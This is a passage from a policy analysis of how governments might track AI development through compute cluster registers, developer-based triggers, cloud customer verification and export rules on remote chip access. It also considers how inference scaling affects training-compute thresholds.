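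On this view, a cluster register is like insurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of about 83 hours per quarterly filing suggests that reporting would be a small burden, at least for the owners of billion-dollar clusters. Even people who think governments will never want to halt AI development may see some value in a register, because Barnett expects a government to need much the same machinery to slow or steer development. He concedes that it would be less useful to a government content with weaker assurance, such as one that relied on lawsuits after an accident.

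Barnett would also need more from a register than the 2023 order could have provided. He cares about the absolute number of chips that governments can't find, which can be large even when the share is small. If the world had 10 million H100s and governments located 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. Those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilization, if their holders could make them work together. The order exempted every cluster below 10^20 FLOP/s, and smugglers would not have reported their chips. A register of large clusters would be a start, but Barnett also wants stricter enforcement against smuggling, chips that prove their own location, and limits on direct sales to small buyers.

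### The case that hardware is a poor guide

#### Hooker on compute and risk

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes the premise that more compute means more risk. Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She accepts that scaling up has worked for a decade and that the largest systems will probably keep growing for a while, but she also points to a trend of small models outperforming much larger ones.

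Her examples include Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms with 8 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates her point, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Its better performance is still strong evidence that compute alone doesn't determine what a model can do.

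Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training techniques, and extra computation when the model answers a question. A count of training FLOP leaves out much of this. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a legislator who picks 10^25 or 10^26 is guessing. A threshold that is too low will give officials too many models to examine, while one that is too high will have no effect. No model in use when she wrote met the US threshold, even though existing models were already causing harm.

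She also objects that the rules define FLOP too loosely, which lets companies choose the counting method that suits them. She recommends replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and with a risk index built from several measures.

Hooker was writing about thresholds for models, and only part of her case applies to clusters. Her complaint about loose definitions applies directly, since neither the order nor the Bureau's draft named a number format. Her evidence on small models applies too, because a developer can train a small model on a cluster that its owner doesn't have to report. But an official can use a cluster register to find out who has a lot of hardware without classing anyone's model as dangerous or claiming to know what the hardware will produce. Her percentile threshold would be awkward for clusters, because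 an owner can't know at the planning stage whether its cluster will rank among the largest of the year.

Some supporters of compute rules accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe such thresholds as imperfect and one tool among many, and suggest further study of "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. Caputo (2025) explains that while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up the first stage of training, governments could follow the resources, predict roughly what the next model would be able to do, and focus on the large companies that could afford it. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending, and expects serious trouble for rules that assume it will continue.

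#### Mueller on distributed computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, denies in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that there is a separate thing called AI for governments to regulate. He argues that the label covers many different computer applications, all of which depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software that he calls the digital ecosystem.

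If Mueller is right, a government can't govern AI through one component such as chips, because the rest of the system could adapt. It would need controls on chips, supervision of cloud companies, rules for data, effective internet governance, and regulation of how people produce and distribute software. No state has authority over all of this, and he thinks trying to acquire it would damage free expression, competition and innovation, and would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree.

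Mueller supports this with history in a related paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*. He traces primitive forms of AI to the 1950s and uses three case studies to argue that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since its rise and has raised the same public concerns all along.

Defenders of hardware rules can answer that the components are easier to separate than Mueller suggests. Companies buy AI chips for a recognizable purpose, and a cluster of 100,000 of them is unlike an ordinary web host. Sastry and colleagues would also exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. Mueller's argument weakens proposals to control AI through chips more than it weakens proposals to count chips. California can list every data center of 10 MW or more without first defining AI. The list includes banks and video services, but it arguably describes the ecosystem Mueller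 has in mind correctly.

### The case for watching the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies. They grant that many risks appear in models, but argue that a company's conduct determines how serious those risks become. A rule about the properties of individual models could miss a developer that lets a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, quietly abolishes an internal safeguard, or combines two models that are harmless separately.

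Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks rather than drug companies. Regulators can examine a drug once and approve it because it stays the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because something it does elsewhere can make its products risky overnight. Advanced AI systems change constantly and depend on the developer's monitoring and security, so their makers are more like banks. There are also few of these companies, with Ball and Ramakrishnan estimating five to ten in the United States.

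Their second argument is that model thresholds become outdated. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The model improved by "thinking" for longer before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below the bill's threshold. The share of training compute spent after the first stage had also risen, from around 1% in the standard account to perhaps 10 or 20%.

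Training compute becomes harder to count as training methods become more complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute an existing model used to write training data for a new one, or the compute lost when a run failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, perhaps all of its everyday use counts as training. A legislature could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their work around the answers.

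Cluster reporting avoids most of these accounting problems, because the number of chips in a building doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a failed run. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a strong case against using training compute as a trigger, but their argument is weaker against asking owners what hardware they have.

#### A spending trigger

The sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model threshold.

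To compare the spending rule with a compute threshold, suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, or $140 million in rent. A company that did one such run a year and spent little on anything else would stay far below the $1 billion trigger. A company that spent $1 billion on rented chips could do seven such runs, and the spending rule would cover it even though it had no hardware to report.

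Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries. But they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as with banking law's tests of common control, and that evasion would be conspicuous because so few companies are at the front of the field. They are less confident about dangerous models from small developers. They think the law would still need to cover the largest companies if such models spread widely, but they have no very good answer for everyone else.

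Another proposal would keep the focus on developers but let them help write the rules. According to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI. In the version the article describes, the organization's rules would bind every frontier developer, under a government agency's supervision.

#### Triggers in state and EU law

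Existing laws mostly mix the approaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how developers will manage severe risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, which deals with one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaints. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue figure.

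Revenue is easier to audit than training compute, and a revenue test spares small companies. But revenue measures past sales, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger measures investment in AI. A new company could raise $5 billion, spend $2 billion on chips and researchers, and have no revenue because it hasn't released a product. It would meet the spending trigger in its first year. Under SB 53, it would have the basic duties once it began a large enough training run, but not the duties of a large developer.

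The European Union's AI Act focuses more on the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and developers of such models have additional duties on risk assessment and incident reporting. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A developer with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 29 days, using a tenth of the chips needed to meet the 2023 order's cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about such growth because it spreads officials' attention over many models that are no longer at the frontier.

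The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The center worries that legal definitions will diverge further, and wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities.

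#### What each kind of report contains

A developer can tell a government far more about AI than the owner of a building can. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a national register of advanced models and specify what developers would have to submit. Their list runs from the number of parameters and the training data to security measures and test results. Developers would register each model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. The following comparison sets their proposal beside the cluster clause of the 2023 order:

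| Information | Cluster report | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | Yes | Not on the list |
| Total speed of the cluster | Yes | General hardware description |
| Who is developing the model | Only if the developer also holds the cluster | Yes |
| Model size, design and training data | No | Yes |
| Compute used in training | No | Yes |
| Security measures and test results | No | Yes |
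| Monitoring after release | No | Yes |
| Timing | When a company acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Before release of the model |

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go beyond a register of models and seek information that an inventory of chips could not supply. A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between these disclosures, even if they did not involve what the company called a new model.

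But a regulator receives a developer's report only if the developer knows about the duty to report and complies with it. McKernon and colleagues propose fining companies that fail to register and requiring businesses to check that any advanced model they use is registered. The second measure would expose an unregistered model once customers began using it, but not one that a company kept for itself or one that a foreign group trained on rented American machines and took home. A spending trigger has a similar weakness, because the government would ask to see a private company's accounts only if it already suspected the company of spending $1 billion on AI.

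A cluster report can help here because it comes from someone other than the developer. Suppose an unknown company rents 110,000 H100s for three months to train a model it doesn't plan to release. Under the 2023 order, the cloud company would have had to report the cluster, and an official could have asked it about the tenant. If the developer rented only 20,000 chips, neither report would be likely to reveal it.

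### Where the views fit together

These proposals conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sastry and colleagues say that compute is only part of governing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for rules on models and uses, and one of their possible triggers is a company's spending on compute. McKernon and colleagues want developers to describe the hardware they used. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that training compute is directly linked to hardware, so a government could align its rules for models with its rules for computing infrastructure.

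The 2023 order did roughly that. If a developer reported a training run of 10^26 FLOP, an official could check whether the clusters it named could finish the run in the time it claimed. If a cloud company reported a new cluster that no known developer had mentioned, the official would have a reason to ask about the customer. Hooker's index of risk could include compute as one measure among several. Mueller's view is the hardest to accommodate, because his objection to "AI governance" covers special rules for AI developers as much as rules for AI chips. He might object least to a general register of data centers that makes no special claims about AI.

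The practical dispute is over how much an official could learn from hardware if developers are silent, mistaken or unknown. That depends on five questions of fact:

- Can cloud companies establish who rents their machines and for what? If they can, a cluster report leads to the developer. If customers can hide behind intermediaries or divide their work among several providers, a government needs the developer to come forward.
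- Does the size of a cluster remain informative as companies use more of their hardware for inference? The argument from persistence implies that it does. A critic can reply that a cluster serving millions of routine requests and one producing a dangerous new model may look the same in the register.
- Can developers train advanced models on many smaller sites? Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on machines that a community of volunteers contributes. Both could make a threshold for single clusters easier to avoid, but they call for different remedies.
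- How fast do better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given capability? Slow progress would leave a government time to adjust its thresholds. Fast progress would strengthen Hooker's case, and Barnett accepts that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Can anyone check the reports without relying on the companies that write them? Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Buildings and power lines should be easier to check than a developer's account of its training run, but an inspector still has to establish what is inside the building.

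## Whether cloud customer checks show who uses the machines

Cluster reports include the name of the chips' owner but not of the customers who rent them. Cloud customer verification requires cloud companies to find out who those customers are and, in some versions, to tell the government when a customer rents a large amount of computing power. Banks have had similar "know your customer" duties for decades.

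### How a check works

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to check customers above a compute threshold, which officials would adjust over time. They see two advantages over controls on chip sales. A government can limit how much computing power a customer rents, and a cloud company can suspend the service at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has shipped.

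Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an American cloud company for 110,000 H100s for a month. The check then has four steps:

1. The cloud company identifies the customer. It asks for a name, an address and payment details, and compares them with documents or other records before it opens the account.
2. It finds the people behind the customer. The Singapore company may be a shell, or a reseller that will pass the chips on to customers of its own. The cloud company asks who owns or controls it, and requires resellers to run the same checks.
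3. It notices the large order. At $2 per chip-hour the bill comes to about $158 million, so nobody in the sales department will overlook it. Someone still has to decide whether the order meets the legal test for a report.
4. It reports the customer to the government, which can then ask the customer what it is doing.

The second step is the most fragile. If the check stops at the shell company, that is the name the government receives.

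### American rules from 2021 to 2024

On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 in response to foreign hacking. The order directed the Commerce Department to make "infrastructure as a service" companies identify their foreign customers and keep records on them (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). These companies rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The department asked for public comments that September but had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed his order two years later.

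Biden extended the customer checks to AI training. Section 4.2(c) of his order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would include at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would give the same details to the US cloud company, which would have to forward them to the department and cut off any reseller that refused to provide them. Section 4.2(d) gave the department 180 days to propose rules under which foreign resellers would verify the identity of their foreign customers.

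Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's size threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data center. The order required both conditions for foreign customers, whereas either a large model or a large cluster was enough to require a domestic company to report.

The threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s was easy to avoid. A foreign company that rented 40,000 H100s could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in about 73 days at 40% utilization. The cloud company would have had nothing to report, because 40,000 H100s fall short of the threshold at either the 16-bit or the 8-bit dense rating.

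The department published its draft rule on January 29, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) described the rule as an extension of checks that other industries already make, and invited comments until April 29. The text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

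Under the draft, every US cloud company would need a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would have to find out whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" (individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it) were US persons. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply. Otherwise the company would collect names, addresses, payment and contact details, and the internet addresses from which the customer connected. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If it couldn't verify someone's identity, it could refuse, restrict or close the account.

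Foreign resellers would need similar programs. A US cloud company that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Each cloud company would have certified its program to the department every year, stating how many customers it had, how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, which foreign resellers it used, and how it detected large training runs. It would not have sent a list of its customers. The government would have learned their names only if investigators asked for particular records, or if a foreign customer trained a "large AI model".

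But the draft did not set a minimum size for such a model. It described what the model might help people do, such as find software vulnerabilities or spread disinformation, and left the technical conditions to "interpretive rules" that the department would issue later. A cloud company therefore could not tell from the draft which customers it would have to report.

AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it by December 2026. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to require training reports. But the customer identification program is also based on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could probably still finish that part.

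### Renting American chips abroad

By then, officials were more worried about Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries. US export controls stop these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that supplying computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there began to serve Chinese customers.

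Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. The chips were GB200s, which have about the same 16-bit rating as the GB300, so together they would reach 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 6% of the cluster threshold in Biden's order, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than a year. Even if an American company had owned the chips, it would not have had to report this customer under the interim test.

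The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau explicit power over such rentals, including by requiring licenses and imposing penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Four senators from both parties had introduced a Senate version the month before. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Like the data-center bills in Congress, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

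The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without the new statute. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments, and it took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to ship AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

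The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. That is less than 1% of the number needed to reach Biden's cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

The rule has suppliers rely on foreign data centers to check their own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should obtain records of those checks, including whether Chinese companies or individuals directly or indirectly own or control the customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. An Indonesian operator may have no reason to answer questions from Washington except that it wants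 the chips. If it starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold after delivery, the operator itself needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. A court might agree. The Bureau also argues that an older rule already required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. NDTV Profit reports that NVIDIA now refuses to sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A percentage limit is weak for large sites, because the owner of 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese company and stay under 50%, even though that is more than 60 times the threshold in the new rule.

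| Measure | Customers covered | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Having an account | No final rule to carry it out |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(c) (2023) | Foreign customers of US cloud companies and their resellers | Training above 10^26 operations on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s | Revoked January 2025 |
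| Draft rule (January 2024) | The same | Opening an account; training a "large AI model" | Apparently never finalized |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Left mostly to the Bureau | Passed the House only |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries | Access to about 760 H100s | In force |

### What a cloud company sees without reading customer data

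In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for cloud companies, which would protect AI models from theft, keep records on large customers, verify what those customers say about their work, and act against those who break the rules. They argue that cloud companies could do much of this without opening anyone's files, because they already collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep the machines running.

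| Question | Can the cloud company answer it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the account? | Usually | Identity and payment records |
| How many chips, of which type, for how long? | Yes | Billing records |
| How much computation in total? | Roughly | Chip-hours, rated speed, estimated utilization |
| Do the chips work on one task together? | Often | Traffic between machines |
| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Sometimes | Patterns in hardware use |
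| What is the model, and what data went into it? | No | The customer's own files |
| What is the model for, and what can it do? | No | The customer's statements, or tests of the model |

A cloud company can use billing records alone to set an upper limit on the computation in a training run. If the foreign company's 40,000 H100s ran continuously for 73 days at the dense 16-bit rating, they would perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the cloud company can be confident that the customer did no more than that in 16-bit arithmetic. The cloud company would have to estimate utilization (40% would just reach 10^26) and assume that all the work went into one model before it could say that the customer passed 10^26.

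Those records don't distinguish a model for designing proteins from one for breaking into computers, because the two could use the same chips for the same number of hours and produce similar network traffic. Biden's interim test at least relied on quantities that a cloud company could estimate. The test in the 2024 draft was whether a model had capabilities useful for cyberattacks, which the cloud company could learn only by asking the customer or testing the model. The promised interpretive rules would have had to make that criterion measurable.

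### A foreign company on a rented cluster

All of these rules address this case, and the checks should work reasonably well against a customer who makes no special effort to hide, but less well against one who uses good legal advice to structure its ownership. If five foreign investors each own 20% of a company, none of them is a beneficial owner under the draft's 25% test, and the cloud company has to work out whether anyone exercises "substantial control".

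A foreign firm could also set up a subsidiary in Delaware, which the draft would count as a US person, like any company organized under US law. The cloud company would still have to look for foreign individuals behind the subsidiary, but Biden's order required a training report only when a foreign person made the deal. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by using the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

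That rule also covers customers of any nationality who train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data center then has to know its customers' customers. An operator in Malaysia can check who owns the Singapore company that rents its chips, but it is much harder to find out whether that company sells the finished model to a buyer in Beijing.

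The rule applies to shipments to foreign countries and transfers within them, so a Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The 2024 draft would have required the American cloud company to identify that customer. Because the draft is unfinished, a Chinese company may face stricter checks when it rents in Jakarta than when it rents in Virginia.

### A domestic laboratory on its own machines

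Customer checks reveal nothing about a developer that owns its chips, as xAI does at Colossus, because there is no cloud company to identify it. Under the 2024 draft, they reveal little more about an American developer that rents, because the cloud company has no further duties once it confirms that the customer and its owners are US persons.

This omission matters because many of the most advanced models come from American companies. It arose because both executive orders relied on emergency powers against foreign threats. Under Biden's order, a domestic developer that rented its chips and did not disclose its model would not have appeared in any report. Egan and Heim's proposal comes closer to filling the gap, because a check based on the amount of compute could apply to domestic customers too, but Congress would probably have to authorize it.

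### A customer with several providers

Suppose a customer wants 120,000 H100s and rents 30,000 from each of four cloud companies. Each company earns about $43 million a month from the customer and knows it well. None has rented out a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s at a dense rating, so none would report under the interim test, even if the customer managed to use all four sites for one training run. If the customer wants the chips for inference, the four sites don't need to be connected.

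The November 2026 rule partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't split a Chinese customer's chips among three connected buildings and count each building separately. But a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators has 7,000 chips, while every operator is below the threshold. If the customer connects the sites itself, they might count as linked, but the operators may have no way of knowing they are connected.

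A government office could add up a customer's rentals across cloud companies if every company reported large tenants and their beneficial owners in the same format. American banks similarly report cash transactions above $10,000 to one office in the Treasury Department, which can combine reports from different banks, and splitting a deposit to stay below the limit is a crime. The reporting threshold for computing power would have to be far below the amount that worries the government. With a threshold of 10,000 H100s, the office would see all four orders for 30,000. The 2024 draft had no way to combine rentals from different companies, because each company would have kept its own customer records.

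### Privacy and cost

The 2024 draft would have made cloud companies collect a lot of personal information from people who have nothing to do with AI. It covered small virtual servers and free trials as well as large clusters, so a student in Brazil who rented a server for a few dollars a month would have had to prove her identity. Americans would have faced some checks too, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, and the draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person.

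Defenders can reply that the records would stay with the cloud company, which would have to limit access to them. That gives some protection, but thieves would still want the identity documents and payment details. Exempting small customers is a better answer. Renting 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, costs about $1.1 million a month. A business that spends this much can reasonably expect questions about who owns it, and checking its documents costs very little by comparison.

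Large customers worry instead that the cloud company will start to watch their work. Heim and colleagues propose relying on billing and operating data. This protects the customer's files, but the data can still be sensitive. A competitor would like to know that a developer has just reserved 50,000 chips for three months, and some cloud companies develop AI models themselves. The 2024 draft would also have pushed companies toward closer monitoring by requiring them to describe their tools for detecting large training runs.

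The cost objection is stronger for the business as a whole than for any single check. Crowell & Moring note that cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building their compliance systems on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. The companies also risk losing foreign customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. Supporters of the checks can answer that the November 2026 rule applies to any foreign data center that uses the controlled chips, whoever runs it, so switching to a European cloud company wouldn't help a Chinese customer. The customer could still switch to Chinese chips, but Telepolis describes these as slower and less efficient.

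### Customers who rent for inference

The draft's definition of training includes "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, but not running a finished model. A foreign group could download a capable model, rent 110,000 H100s for a year and use thousands of copies to look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The cloud company would have no training run to report, even though attacks launched from rented American servers were the original reason for the 2021 order.

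The duty to identify customers would still apply if computing shifted from training to inference, because it begins when a customer opens an account. Only the duty to report depends on training. A customer using reinforcement learning could generate the model's attempts on one company's machines and update the parameters on another's, so the first company would see only inference.

Many people use a model without renting a machine. They send requests to the developer, which rents the machines, so the cloud company's records contain the developer's name but nothing about the users, and only the developer could identify them.

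The Bureau of Industry and Security has moved away from training as the trigger. In May 2025 it warned companies that supplying advanced chips to cloud providers to train models for Chinese firms was a "red flag", according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Its November 2026 rule refers to "training or running" advanced models and depends on how much computing power the customer can use. An operator can apply that test from its contracts and billing records, without working out what the chips are doing.

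A threshold based on capacity also covers ordinary businesses, and the Bureau made an exception for one large group of them. No license is needed if the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement. To rely on this exception, a supplier or data center has to know what the customer is running, and it mostly has to take the customer's word for that.

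## Whether hardware reports stay informative as inference grows

Besides using larger training runs, developers now also make language models more capable by letting a trained model do far more computation on each task, as OpenAI did with o1. Researchers call this inference scaling. A training-compute threshold does not count this extra computation. A cluster report covers the chips that perform it, but gives their speed in a unit that suits training better than inference.

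### How a model gains from extra inference

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using more compute on a task. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can break the problem into steps and revise them. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a program or a majority vote picks one.

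Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can test whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The model hasn't changed, but the task takes 100 times as much computation. Without a reliable test, the gain shrinks because nobody knows which answer to keep, and the most common one may be wrong. If the problem needs an idea that the model never produces, more attempts don't help.

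Agents use both methods. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and a developer can run hundreds of them on parts of one project.

### What this does to training thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, worked out the consequences for AI law in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Earlier studies had suggested that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the first stage of training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

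effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26 (Ord's own figure is 10^27). It needs about 720 times the usual inference to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But its training compute remains a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, however much inference it uses.

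A legislator could add inference to the threshold, but Ord thinks this would make it a different and more difficult kind of rule. Existing thresholds are meant to separate dangerous objects from harmless ones. A combined threshold would depend on use, so the same model could exceed it for one customer but not for another. In the Forethought essay he suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference, though he concedes that this would be more complicated.

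The February 2025 essay warned that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. In the milder version published that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training also gain from extra inference and are still likely to be the most capable. Current methods also plateau at a point where more inference adds nothing, though developers keep pushing that point back. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

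The milder version seems more convincing. The factor of 0.7 is an average over tasks that differ widely, and the gains are largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A training threshold can still help officials find the leading models, but they can't assume that everything below it is weak. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly treats thresholds as a useful first screen and notes that those in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom don't cover inference. The EU's code of practice does require developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model, but only once the model has come under the rules.

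### How developers divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how they use their chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the division from financial filings and press reports. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the training runs behind their released models:

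| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the operations is probably higher than their share of the spending.

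According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (serving customers) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60–40 split.

If final training runs still took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they took only about 5% of its compute overall. A regulator who monitored only those runs would miss the other 95%, while a complete register of the clusters OpenAI used would cover all of OpenAI's compute.

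The figures don't show that inference has become the dominant use of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 65% inference share for Meta's language model in 2022, which is higher than either company's share in 2025. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and much of today's R&D also consists of inference, in reinforcement learning and in producing synthetic data. Total capacity, however, has clearly grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

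A developer can't always move computing capacity from serving customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no control over those machines.

### What a cluster's capacity still shows

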